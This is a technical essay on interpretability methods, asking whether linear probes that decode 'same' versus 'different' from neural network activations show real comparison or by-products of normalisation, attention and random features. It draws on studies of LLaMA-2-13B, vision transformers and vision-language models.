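A probe that receives both the average and the maximum of u and v can recover |u − v| exactly. For one-hot encodings, the maximum alone is enough, since its entries add up to 1 for identical items and 2 for different ones. Scaling each pooled vector to unit length also creates an interaction, because the length of u + v depends on the dot product u·v. Standardising each activation with a mean and variance computed over the whole dataset does not create one, because it applies the same linear operation to every pair.

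### Running the network on one item at a time

The most decisive control is to repeat the experiment with encodings in which the network cannot have compared the two items. The researcher runs the network on each item alone, joins the recorded vectors for every pair, and trains the probe again. For an image network, the researcher shows each object in its usual place and leaves the other place empty. For a language model, a neutral word can replace the missing one so that the remaining word keeps its position. The pairs, labels, folds, pooling and weight penalty should stay the same.

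If the probe still succeeds when the network receives the two items separately, the network cannot have made the comparison, so the success must come from the choice of pairs or from the probe. If a probe reaches 95% when the network receives both items together and 93% when it receives them separately, the 95% is very weak evidence of an interaction term. If the separate runs give 50% instead, the 95% is unlikely to come from unequal frequencies, a fixed order or a comparison in the probe's input.

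The control probe should also have about as many weights as the original probe. If the original probe reads a single vector, such as the activations at the last token, the researcher can add the two separately recorded vectors instead of joining them.

Removing an item may also change how the network encodes the other one, which could make a shortcut harder to detect in the separate runs. In a complete design, the additive part of the original activations, μ + α(x) + β(y), is a closer substitute. It keeps each item's average contribution when paired with the other items but contains no interaction term.

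A control that runs the network on each item separately does not rule out memorisation. When the network receives both items together, a small, arbitrary interaction between them lets a probe memorise pairs. That interaction is absent when the network receives the items one at a time, so the probe could score 100% in the original experiment and 50% in the control without any signal for sameness as such. Only a test on held-out items would show that the probe had memorised the pairs.

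## Equality signals that arise as a by-product

A network can mix two items for reasons other than comparing them. Some very common operations produce an interaction term from which a linear probe can decode whether the two items are the same, even when the network's weights are random.

### Normalisation

Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard length, which keeps training stable. This step can make equality readable by itself. Suppose that each item's encoding is a vector of length 1, at right angles to the encodings of all other items. An attention head copies both encodings to one position and adds them. That position also holds a constant vector u, which has length 1, is at right angles to every item and is present whatever the input. So far everything is additive, and the coordinate along u is 1 for every pair. The network then divides the whole vector by its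 length:

| Pair | Vector before division | Squared length | Coordinate along u after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | u + 2x | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1/√5 = 0.447 |
| Different | u + x + y | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1/√3 = 0.577 |

A probe that outputs "same" when this coordinate is below 0.51 classifies every pair correctly. Adding a vector to itself gives a longer sum than adding two vectors at right angles, so the division shrinks the constant more when the items match. The coordinate depends only on whether the items match, so the probe also works on held-out items.

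This also works when the encodings aren't at right angles. With the ±1 coding of the coloured shapes and the same constant, the coordinate is 0.333 for identical items, 0.447 when one feature differs and 1 when both differ. However, the two items must share directions. If the network kept them in separate blocks of entries, as in a joined vector, every pair of unit-length items would have the same total length, so the coordinate would be the same for every pair.

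Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, use the same effect to solve XOR. Their construction keeps only the difference between the two bits (up to a scale factor), adds a constant second coordinate of 0.5 and divides the resulting vector by its length. The second coordinate becomes 1 when the bits agree and 0.577 when they differ. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the activations, but they show that linear maps before and after it can reproduce division by length alone. They also prove that a network whose only nonlinearity is layer normalisation, with three units per layer, can fit any labelling of m points if the number of layers grows in proportion to m.

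In a real network the signal may be faint. If the constant has length 10 instead of 1, the two values are 0.981 and 0.990. For a large constant of length c, the gap is about 1/c². A researcher can check for this effect by also probing the activations just before the division, where a probe would fail in this example.

### Competition for attention

Attention weights add up to 1, so an item that attracts attention takes it away from the others. Suppose that a head searches for blue objects, perhaps because the network has to report whether a picture contains any. It gives blue items a score of 2 and red items a score of 0, and it copies a value of 1 for blue and 0 for red. A second head attends equally to both items and copies the same values. Neither head compares anything, and yet the difference between their outputs is an XOR:

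| Colours | Head that searches for blue | Head that averages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One red, one blue | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Both blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one red and one blue item, the searching head gives the blue one a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. Two similar heads for shape would give a second such difference. A linear probe that adds the two differences gets 0 for identical items and at least 0.38 for all other pairs, so it classifies all sixteen pairs of coloured shapes correctly.

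This is an example of the earlier suggestion that a network may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present. The normalisation signal would appear in an untrained network, but this signal depends on a head that has learned to attend to blue.

### Wide untrained layers

A layer with random weights can also make equality readable if it is wide enough. Each unit takes a random weighted sum of entries from both items and applies a ReLU. A unit that computed ReLU(x + y − 1) from two bits would be 1 only when both are 1, and the earlier example with a pair of blue items showed that adding such a unit is enough for a probe to read XNOR. Random weights rarely produce that exact unit, but many units respond to some weaker or messier interaction between the items, and a probe can be trained to combine them.

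The theory of random features explains how this works. Suppose the function we want equals an average over all possible random units, with each unit's output multiplied by a suitable coefficient. A real layer contains a random sample of d units. If the probe averages their outputs using the same coefficients, its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the maximum size of a unit's output and R² is the mean square of the coefficients. Doubling the width halves this error bound. Functions that change abruptly between similar inputs generally need larger coefficients, and so more units.

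Other theorems deal directly with separating two classes. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) gives a proof that uses two random ReLU layers. If the first layer is wide enough, a hyperplane can separate each point of one class from the whole of the other class. For equality, this means that each "same" pair has a group of units that all output 0 for it, while every "different" pair activates at least one of them. The group's total is then zero for that "same" pair and positive for all "different" pairs. The second layer combines these tests, one for each "same" pair, so that a single weighted sum can separate "same" from "different".

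*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) extends this to classes that are unions of finitely many convex regions, some of which may be unbounded. Regions from opposite classes must be a positive distance apart and meet a further condition that only unbounded regions can violate. Any finite set of items with distinct encodings meets these requirements, because each pair of items is a single point. With high probability, two sufficiently wide random layers will therefore make equality perfectly readable by a linear probe.

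The width that Liu and Yang prove sufficient can grow exponentially with the number of regions in one class, and it rises steeply as the gap between the classes shrinks. A real network may need far fewer units, but we can't tell from the theorem whether a layer of 768 units is enough. The theorem also concerns a fixed set of pairs, so it gives no reason to expect the same probe to work on new items.

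### When an untrained network matches a trained one

Kutluozen and colleagues used a small simulation to measure how wide a random network must be for a linear probe to recover the numbers encoded in its input. They drew two numbers between −1 and 1, converted them into 256 cosines with random frequencies, and passed the cosines through a two-layer ReLU network. At a width of about 100, the probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, and its results were indistinguishable from those on a network trained for the task.

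They propose three other measurements that might separate the two cases:

- Reverse predictivity is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the probed factors can predict. It is low if the factors are readable but most of the activity concerns something else.
- Spectral concentration is the extent to which the directions of greatest variance are themselves linear functions of the factors.
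- Out-of-distribution generalisation is the accuracy of the probe under conditions that differ from those it was trained on.

At a width of 1,024, the probe recovered the numbers equally well from every network. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without it and about 0.2 for the random network. The networks differed less in generalisation. A probe trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points farther out still explained 89% of the variance for the random network, compared with nearly 100% for the trained ones.

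Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the measurements to six pretrained vision transformers and to untrained copies of each, using the drawn scenes of people and animals described earlier. The ranges across the six were:

| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in position explained by the probe | 0.86–0.91 | 0.45–0.74 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.17–0.26 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.21–0.27 | 0.02–0.04 |
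| Correlation when the drawing style changes | 0.26–0.48 | 0.02–0.31 |

Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration separate the groups clearly here. Transfer between drawing styles does not always separate them. For CLIP, the correlation was 0.34 with pretrained weights and 0.31 with random ones. On other images, reverse predictivity can be higher for the untrained network. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, it was 0.67 for the untrained version of one transformer and 0.11 for the pretrained version, although the probe explained 96% of the variance for both. The raw pixels scored 0.84, so an untrained network can score well by staying close to its input.

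None of these experiments tested equality, so they are only limited evidence about it. A linear probe on the pixels of shrunken copies of the drawn scenes explained 99.5% of the variance in position, so position was readable without a network mixing anything. The simulation has a similar weakness, because the 256 cosines are random features and may already have made the two numbers readable. When two objects are drawn separately on a plain background, a linear probe on the pixels can only add a score for one object to a score for the other. An untrained network that makes equality readable in such pictures has therefore created an interaction between the objects, whereas a network from which position can be read may only have preserved position information that was already in the pixels.

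### XORs in LLaMA-2-13B

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested whether the language model LLaMA-2-13B contains XORs that it has no evident use for. Marks took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their 1,500 negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input had three binary features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. Marks recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop and trained logistic regression on 80% of the inputs.

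One of the targets was the XOR of "Alice" and "not". A language model has no obvious reason to compute this, but probes decoded it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The same happened with other pairs of features, including whether a random text ended in "true" or "false" and whether the next word was "banana" or "shed".

Marks also subtracted the mean activation of the negated inputs from each negated input's activation, and did the same for the unnegated ones. This prevents a linear probe from reading "not", but a probe could still read the XOR. The signal therefore did not come from a difference between the average activations of negated and unnegated inputs.

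To test whether the XOR signal came only from having many dimensions, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which kept their values but destroyed the arrangement learned in training. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two did not exceed 75%, the most that an additive score can reach.

The original result is less surprising because any interaction between two binary features is an XOR signal, so the model did not have to compute XOR specifically rather than some other combination of "Alice" and "not". The near-perfect accuracy does show that the interaction was consistent across statements.

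### Replications and objections

Similar experiments had mixed results, so XORs are evidently not always readable. One used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, each with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes read the name and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but read the XOR of the two with at most 75% accuracy, depending on the layer. In another experiment, on the much smaller language model Pythia-70m, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training.

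Another objection was to how Marks split the data. Some accuracies on the shuffled network were below 50%. Marks traced this to the random split, which can mislead a probe as holding out the pair of red circles did earlier. If more than half of the training statements about India happen to be true, more than half of the test statements about India must be false.

The same problem affects the XOR. A statement and its negation have the same speaker but differ in "not", so they have opposite XOR labels. When a random 80% of the inputs are used for training, most test statements have their negation in the training set, so a probe that memorises cities will tend to get them wrong. This could have lowered the shuffled network's score. Marks reran the probes on 10,000 generated texts to check the accuracies below 50%.

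The shuffled network is only one kind of untrained network. Another respondent passed vectors of random bits through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Probes could read XORs when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when all the bits were independent. This is likely because any two of many independent bits make up only a small part of each unit's input, and the rest act as noise. Copying a few bits many times gives each one more influence. Features in transformers are often redundant in this way, though perhaps not to the same degree.

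### Why a readable XOR can be weak

If XORs were as strong in the activations as the features, many ordinary probes would fail to generalize. Suppose a probe learns to detect feature a from examples in which feature b never varies. On those examples the XOR of a and b is either a copy of a or its opposite, so the probe will use it too. If a has strength 1 in one direction and the XOR has strength ρ in another, the probe weights the two directions in the ratio 1 to ρ. Its score for the correct answer is then proportional to 1 + ρ² on the training examples, but to 1 − ρ² when b takes its other value. If the strengths are equal, the score falls to zero and the probe does no better than chance. If ρ = ½, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and the probe still gives the right answer.

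Marks's results are consistent with a model representing the XOR of two features more weakly than the features themselves. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, though transfer from unnegated to negated statements was poorer. "Not" and "Alice" were prominent in the first and third principal components (the directions of greatest and third-greatest variance), but their XOR was visible only from the sixth component onwards.

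A toy network gives a possible explanation. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained one layer of 1,000 ReLU units, followed by a linear readout, to compute the AND of every pair among 100 binary inputs, of which only three were active at a time. With 4,950 pairs, the network could not give each AND its own unit. Instead, every unit received all the inputs, with weights that took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs, this divides the units into four types. If we ignore the other inputs and give each unit a constant of 0.05, their outputs and the readout weights for each function are:

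| Inputs or function | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output for 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Output for 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights to read AND | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Weights to read the first input | 4 | 2.67 | −4 | −2.67 |
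| Weights to read XOR | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | −13.33 |

The network learned only AND, but the same units allow a probe to read XOR or any other function of the two inputs. Reading XOR takes larger weights, however. The vector of its four weights has a length of 16.3, compared with 6.8 for the first input. A penalty on large weights will therefore usually lead a probe to use the plain feature, which would explain why ordinary probes still generalise. Newgas notes that the opposite can happen for some proportions of positive and negative weights if the penalty is on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

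The readouts looked similar when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the second. Useful computation on AND can therefore make XOR readable, but so can a wide random layer. Real networks are noisier than the table because other active inputs change each unit's output, so the readout has to average over many units to cancel the noise.

### Repeated pictures in monkey cortex

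Brains also produce a signal for sameness when a picture appears twice. In *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*, Meyer and Rust (2018) recorded from 799 units in a high-level visual area of two monkeys while the monkeys reported whether they had seen each picture before. When a picture appeared twice in a row, the average response to the second showing was about 11% weaker. The reduction shrank as more pictures came in between. This weakening, called repetition suppression, is an interaction between the present picture and an earlier one, because the response depends on whether the two match.

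The signal could be a consequence of adaptation, in which cells respond less to what they have recently responded to. But the monkeys needed this information for their task, and a weighted sum of the responses closely predicted how often they would recognise a picture after each delay, better than a plain count of all the spikes did. This fits with the brain using the signal, although a correlation can't prove that it does.

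A repeated picture can also raise activity, at least in theory. Sugase-Miyamoto, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Short-Term Memory Trace in Rapidly Adapting Synapses of Inferior Temporal Cortex*, propose that the strength of each synapse briefly changes to match the input it receives from the first picture. The second picture's inputs are then multiplied by these strengths, so the total activity is a dot product of the two pictures and is highest for a match. In this model, unlike in simple adaptation, the purpose of the synaptic change is to compare the pictures.

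### Can a probe tell a by-product from a comparison?

These cases all contain an interaction term, so they satisfy that step in the chain of conclusions set out earlier. But they make it much harder to infer from an interaction term that the network computes sameness. The size of the signal, its transfer to new items and its absence from an untrained network might each seem to support that inference.

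A signal's small size is weak evidence that it is a by-product. In the normalisation example with sixteen items and equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, sameness accounts for only 0.8% of the variance in the activations, although a probe reads it perfectly. Sameness would also account for 0.8% of the variance in a network that encodes the two items separately, as one-hot vectors, and has a dedicated match unit whose output is 0.25 for "same" and 0 for "different". The match unit exists to compare the items, yet reverse predictivity would be as low for it as for the by-product of normalisation. A large signal is somewhat more informative, because training is more likely to strengthen something the network needs, but an operation early in the network can also produce a large interaction that the network does not need.

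Transfer to held-out items shows that an equality signal is general and not memorised, but it is no better as a test of whether the signal serves a purpose or is a by-product. The normalisation signal transfers perfectly, and even hidden units that barely move from their random starting values can support a general rule for equality if the readout learns from enough items. Conversely, a network could learn to compare only the words in its training data, and its probe would fail on new ones.

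An untrained baseline is the most useful of the three because it exposes signals that come from the architecture alone. It can't identify what training added, which may be only a head that attends to blue or a layer that computes ANDs. The baseline also depends on details such as layer width and input redundancy, so several random networks are better than one.

A closer comparison would use two networks with the same architecture and inputs, one trained on a task that requires comparing the items and the other on a task that does not. A much stronger or more reliable equality signal in the first network would be evidence that the need to compare had shaped the signal. This comparison is seldom possible for large pretrained models because their training includes so many different tasks.

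Even an improved probe on earlier activations does not measure what later layers do with them. A later layer may start to use a signal that began as a by-product of normalisation. The division by length then serves as the network's comparator, although the activations at that point can be the same as before. One reply to Marks proposed an intermediate case, in which a network computes many combinations of features early on because some may be useful later. Whether we should say that such a network computes sameness depends on how the later layers use the result.

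## Same-different probes in vision models

In 2024, Lepori and colleagues looked in vision transformers for a signal of whether two items are the same, then altered it to test whether later layers use it. Altering the signal in one of the middle layers reliably changed the network's answer. The evidence that the signal works the same way regardless of what the items are is weaker, and other studies of vision models suggest that a direction found with one kind of picture often fails on another.

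### A task with two levels of comparison

The pictures show simple objects on a white background. Sixteen shapes and sixteen colours give 256 different objects. The pixels of a red object vary randomly around an average red, with new values in every picture, so a network cannot rely on comparing one pixel from each object. Each object fits exactly into one patch of the transformer's grid, or into four in models with smaller patches, so it has its own tokens.

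In the relational match-to-sample task, each picture contains two pairs of objects. One pair is always in the top left corner, and the other can be anywhere else. The network has to answer "same" if both pairs match or if neither does:

| Corner pair | Other pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| match | match | same |
| match | no match | different |
| no match | match | different |
| no match | no match | same |

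The answer is the XNOR of two pair judgements. If a layer encodes these judgements separately, a linear probe can read each of them but not the answer, so the network needs a second nonlinear step to combine them. The four combinations of judgements are equally common, so knowing whether one pair matches does not help predict the answer.

Lepori and colleagues trained six versions of a twelve-layer transformer on this task, and six more on the ordinary task with two objects. One version started from random weights and the others from earlier training on large image collections. Besides CLIP, these were an ImageNet version, which had learned to classify pictures, and DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, which had learned from pictures without labels. Their accuracy on test pictures was:

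| Starting point | Two objects | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| MAE | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet | 97.5% | 89.3% |
| DINO | 95.6% | 87.7% |
| Random weights | 80.5% | 50.1% |

The model trained from random weights partly learned to compare two objects but did not learn to compare two pairs at all, which is consistent with the second task requiring another nonlinear step.

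### Where the signal appears

Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of the CLIP version to classify each pair as "same" or "different", rather than to predict the final answer. Probe accuracy reached its ceiling at layer 5 (counting from 0) and stayed high in the remaining layers.

The probe computes two weighted sums from a vector of activations, one for "same" and one for "different". A pair has eight tokens when each object fills four patches, and Lepori and colleagues do not specify how they combined the tokens' activations into one vector. Zhou averaged the activations over all tokens. Averaging does not compare the objects, and it means the probe applies the same weights to both.

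As argued earlier, an additive score with equal weights gets at least one pair wrong in any sample that contains a "different" pair whose objects also appear in "same" pairs. If the probe instead read one token at a time, its score on separate encodings would depend on only one object. Near-perfect accuracy therefore points to an interaction term under either method, unless Lepori and colleagues took the maximum over tokens.

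The attention pattern changes at about the same depth. Lepori and colleagues measured attention from each object's tokens to the same object, its partner, the other pair and the background. Attention within an object peaked at layer 3 and attention to its partner at layer 5. Attention between the pairs peaked next, and then attention to the background dominated. This order fits a network that first encodes each object, then compares the objects in each pair, and finally compares the results.

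The peak does not show whether the attention weights made the comparison or a later operation did.

Training experiments give better evidence that this attention matters. Lepori and colleagues trained again from random weights, with one added loss term that encouraged separate encodings of shape and colour and another that encouraged attention between the two objects of a pair. Either term alone left accuracy on the two-pair task at about 49%, but together they raised it to 85.6%. Adding terms for attention within objects and between pairs brought it to 91.4%.

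### Changing one pair's judgement

To test whether the network uses the signal, Lepori and colleagues added the probe's weight vector for "different" to the token activations of a matching pair and checked whether the network then answered as if the pair no longer matched. They did the reverse with pairs that did not match. At layer 5, the intervention reliably changed the answer.

The two-pair task makes this result more convincing than it would be with only two objects. With two objects, adding a vector for "different" might push the output towards "different" without affecting any comparison. With two pairs, adding the vector has to change the answer from "same" to "different" if the other pair matches, and from "different" to "same" if it does not. A vector that always pushed the output one way would succeed in only about half of the pictures.

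As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the vector for "same" to pairs that already matched, and the vector for "different" to pairs that did not. The answers hardly changed, so adding a vector of this kind does not by itself disrupt the network. This control only pushes a judgement further from the threshold, so testing whether the direction is special would require adding random vectors of the same length.

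The intervention also worked well for DINOv2, but much less well for DINO, ImageNet and MAE. For DINO and ImageNet, halving or doubling the added vector made little difference. All three models solve most of the two-pair pictures, so they must compare the objects. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models do not have one direction for "same" and one for "different" that apply whatever the objects look like.

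### Why the signal stays readable after it stops mattering

After layer 5, the probe for CLIP remained accurate, but the intervention's success rate fell steeply. One likely reason is that the network had already used the pair judgements, and the signal remained in the activations. The network may also have copied the judgement elsewhere. After layer 6, object tokens attend almost entirely to the background, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network stores information there. Changing the object tokens would then leave the copy intact.

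Some of the decline could come from the size of the intervention, because Lepori and colleagues added the probe's weights without rescaling them. If activations grow from layer to layer, a probe needs smaller weights to produce the same score, so the added vector shrinks as the activations grow. The intervention could also have shifted the scores of the possible answers without changing which one is highest. *From Perception to Integration* (2026), which combines linear readouts with interventions on vision-language models, notes that this can happen.

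The layer where a probe works best is a poor guide to where to intervene. A researcher who probed only layer 10 would have found a near-perfect sameness signal and might have concluded that the network was using it there. In CLIP, the layer where accuracy first reached its ceiling was a better guide, but only the intervention could confirm this.

### New objects and untrained networks

Lepori and colleagues trained and tested the probe on pictures of the same 256 objects in different arrangements. There are only 256 possible "same" pairs, so the probe could in principle have learned to add up the outputs of separate match detectors, one for each object.

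The intervention could succeed even if none of the network's match detectors worked for a new object. Suppose the network has 256 such detectors and its later layers add up their outputs. The probe's direction would then combine all of them, and moving the activations along it would change the total for any pair.

The network's answers are better evidence of generalisation. A CLIP version with larger patches was right on 97.4% of two-pair pictures with familiar objects and on 90.5% with new shapes in new colours. When Lepori and colleagues trained it on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, it scored 98.3% on both familiar and unfamiliar combinations, and 86.2% with new shapes in new colours. The network can therefore compare objects it did not encounter in this training. Running the existing layer 5 probe on these pictures would show whether its direction also marks "same"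 for them.

The networks differ more in how well they generalise to a different style of picture. Lepori and colleagues took the networks trained on images of two objects and tested them, without further training, on realistic computer-generated scenes of objects on a table. CLIP was right on 93.9% of the scenes, but DINOv2 was right on only 48.0%, although its attention also moved from within objects to between them.

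The paper also reports no probe of an untrained network. Ordinary operations such as normalisation can make equality readable, so we cannot tell how much of the probe's accuracy came from training. The increase in accuracy up to layer 5 is some evidence that training contributed, because the earlier layers also contain attention and normalisation. This evidence is weak because attention in those layers stays mostly within objects, which gives them less opportunity to mix the two items. The intervention is stronger evidence because it shows that the trained network uses the signal, whether or not an untrained network would also contain it.

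### Matching colours instead of objects

A network can also appear to detect sameness when it compares only one feature. Suppose items have many binary features, including colour, and each "different" pair consists of two random items. A detector that checks only whether the colours match gets every "same" pair right, along with the roughly half of "different" pairs whose colours differ. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 75%. This equals the ceiling for additive scores only by coincidence, because the detector computes an XNOR, which is not additive. Checking two features gives 87.5%, and checking three gives 93.8%.

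A colour detector does even better when the objects have few features or many possible colours. Among the four coloured shapes, only four of the twelve "different" pairs share a colour, so its balanced accuracy is 83.3%. In Lepori and colleagues' pictures, each object has 255 possible non-matching partners, of which only 15 share its colour. If the "different" pairs are a random sample, the detector's balanced accuracy is 97.1%.

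It would also reach 94.3% overall accuracy on the two-pair task, because it would make mistakes only on pairs that do not match, and two mistakes in the same picture would cancel out. CLIP and DINOv2 exceed this, but MAE, ImageNet and DINO do not.

Lepori and colleagues have further evidence that CLIP uses both colour and shape. They searched its activations for one set of directions that carries colour and another that carries shape. They then took pictures in which the two objects differed only in colour, and replaced the colour part of one object's activations so that it matched the other's. In the early layers, this usually changed the answer from "different" to "same". The corresponding change to shape had the same effect. The layer 5 probe could still rely mainly on colour. Reporting its accuracy separately for pairs that share a colour, a shape or neither would show whether it does.

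Tartaglini and colleagues made such a breakdown for the answers of networks trained on objects with a shape, a colour and a texture. The "different" objects in training differed in all three, so comparing any one of them was enough. The table gives the share of pictures that each network classified as "same":

| What the objects share | Random start, coloured objects | CLIP, coloured objects | CLIP, plain grey objects |
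|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape | 15% | 1% | 4% |
| Colour | 86% | 12% | 0% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% | 24% |
| Colour and shape | 87% | 41% | 47% |
| Colour and texture | 96% | 89% | 2% |
| All three | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The network that started from random weights was 91% accurate on ordinary test pictures, but it relied almost entirely on colour. CLIP scored close to 100%, but it classified 89% of pairs as "same" when they shared colour and texture but not shape. After training on plain grey objects, it misclassified only 2% of these pairs. All these networks end in a linear classifier, so a probe on the last layer could be misleading in the same way. A test set with many pairs that differ in only one feature would expose the problem.

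Even a network that uses every feature may detect close similarity rather than equality. Tartaglini and colleagues trained CLIP on random closed curves, which they call squiggles, and tested it on pictures in which each "different" pair was an object and its mirror image. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs of objects, because the network often classified mirror images as "same".

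On pairs of rectangles, the same network almost always answered "same", but its score for "same" averaged 3.82 when the rectangles matched and 3.45 when they differed. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the network's similarity threshold is too low for such similar objects.

### Giving the network new vectors to compare

To test how general the comparison is, Lepori and colleagues used the directions for colour and shape to insert new vectors into the network. In a picture whose objects differed only in colour, they replaced both objects' colour vectors with the same new vector. A fully general comparison should then give the answer "same". In a picture with matching objects, they inserted two different new vectors, which should give "different". They made the vectors in four ways:

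| New vector | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of the vectors from two real objects | Most successful |
| Average of the vectors from two real objects | Partly successful |
| Each entry drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real objects | Limited success |
| Each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution | No success |

The interventions worked best at layers 2 and 3, shortly before the objects begin to attend strongly to each other. Their success with sums shows that the network has not just memorised the vectors of particular objects, although their failures show that it cannot compare arbitrary vectors.

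The average of two vectors is half their sum, so both point in the same direction. Two sums of random object vectors are typically about 1.4 times as far apart as two single object vectors, while two averages are about 0.7 times as far apart. If the network detects close similarity, it may treat two different averages as the same. This would explain part of the gap between sums and averages, although the lengths of the vectors may also matter.

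The failures with random vectors are less informative. Drawing each entry separately destroys the correlations between entries, so other parts of the network may process the result unpredictably. A comparison that works for every colour the network is likely to encounter can still fail on such vectors.

### From one kind of picture to another

Content invariance requires that one direction mark "same" in different kinds of pictures. The CLIP probes of Tartaglini and colleagues, which they trained without changing the network, mostly failed this test. The table gives their accuracy, always on objects absent from training:

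| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 81.9% | 51.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 50.0% | 94.4% | 53.1% | 58.5% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 50.0% | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 50.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

The probes succeeded on held-out items of the same kind, so they had not merely memorised objects. But a probe trained on squiggles was at chance on handwritten characters, and vice versa, even though two items count as the same in both sets when their shapes match. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that these probes separate the classes using some signal other than matching shape.

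An accuracy of 50% can also mean that the direction transfers but the threshold does not. If all scores are higher on the new pictures, a probe may label every pair "same" even though matching pairs still score highest. This happened in the paper's fully trained networks. CLIP trained on coloured shapes had only 55% accuracy on handwritten characters, but an AUROC of 0.91. The paper reports only accuracy for its probes, so some of the failures in the table may come from the threshold rather than the direction.

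Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined concept directions in 46 vision models. The concepts, which did not include sameness, look different in different kinds of pictures. The change from two to three, for example, can appear in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots or spheres. For each kind of picture, they matched similar examples of "two" and "three", subtracted their embeddings and averaged the differences to obtain a direction. They then measured how well this direction agreed with other embedding differences from the same kind of picture and from other kinds.

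Across all concepts, agreement was above chance in 99.1% of tests within one kind of picture, but in only 52.2% of tests across kinds. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity. Transfer depended strongly on the concept. The change from dog to horse transferred in 99.3% of tests, from two to three in 46.9%, and from dry to wet in 18.3%.

Whether the direction from two to three transferred also depended on the model. In a transformer trained on image labels, it failed to transfer in eight of twelve combinations. In CLIP it transferred in all twelve, but weakly. The average cosine similarity was between 0.08 and 0.29 across kinds of picture, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind.

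Sameness may be more like number than like "dog" or "horse", because matching squiggles and matching photographs need not have any visible feature in common. A direction for "same" found in one set of pictures may therefore not work in another. Sonthalia and colleagues also used their directions as probes, and set a new threshold for each kind of picture from five examples per class. Resetting the threshold this way for the sameness probes would show whether a probe fails because of its direction or its threshold.

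### Objects and relations in vision-language models

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied newer models with a different relational match-to-sample task. A vision-language model sees two sample pictures that share a made-up name and has to choose which of two other pictures also has that name. The samples share a pattern, such as small, large, small. One candidate repeats the pattern with new objects, while the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. To recognise the pattern in this example, the model has to compare objects within each picture, because the outer two are the same size and the middle one is not.

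At each layer, Minegishi and colleagues took one vector per picture and computed the cosine similarity of every two pictures. They correlated these similarities with two ideal cases, one where the samples resemble the candidate with the same pattern and one where they resemble the candidate with the same objects. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, early layers grouped the pictures by object and later layers grouped them by pattern. The change came about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. Qwen3.5-0.8B grouped the pictures by object at every layer, and chose the matching pattern only half the time.

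The researchers compute the cosine similarity between two pictures themselves, so it does not show that the model compared them. But if pictures with different objects and the same pattern have similar vectors, the model has probably compared the objects within each picture. The apparent competition between objects and patterns comes partly from the measure, because perfect grouping by object and perfect grouping by pattern have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. A layer that groups pictures perfectly by object must therefore have a negative score for pattern.

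Minegishi and colleagues also set the outputs of selected attention heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero. These were the heads that most supported the choice of the matching pattern in an earlier intervention. The model then chose the matching pattern at these rates:

| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest one | 86.7% | 100% |
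| Strongest three | 50.0% | 100% |

The direct answers clearly depended on these heads, but the 50% rate is surprising. If the heads carried only the pattern, the model should have fallen back on matching objects and scored well below 50%. A model that always chose the same letter would score exactly 50%, because every trial appeared with the candidates in both orders. The heads may therefore help turn a comparison into a choice of letter, rather than make the comparison.

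The three heads also seem to matter outside this task. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids, removing them reduced accuracy more than removing three random heads. This is a weak control, because most heads had a negligible effect in the earlier intervention.

When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it chose the matching pattern every time even without the three heads. So a model that can no longer answer directly after an intervention may still have some access to the relation.

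## Equality information that a linear probe misses

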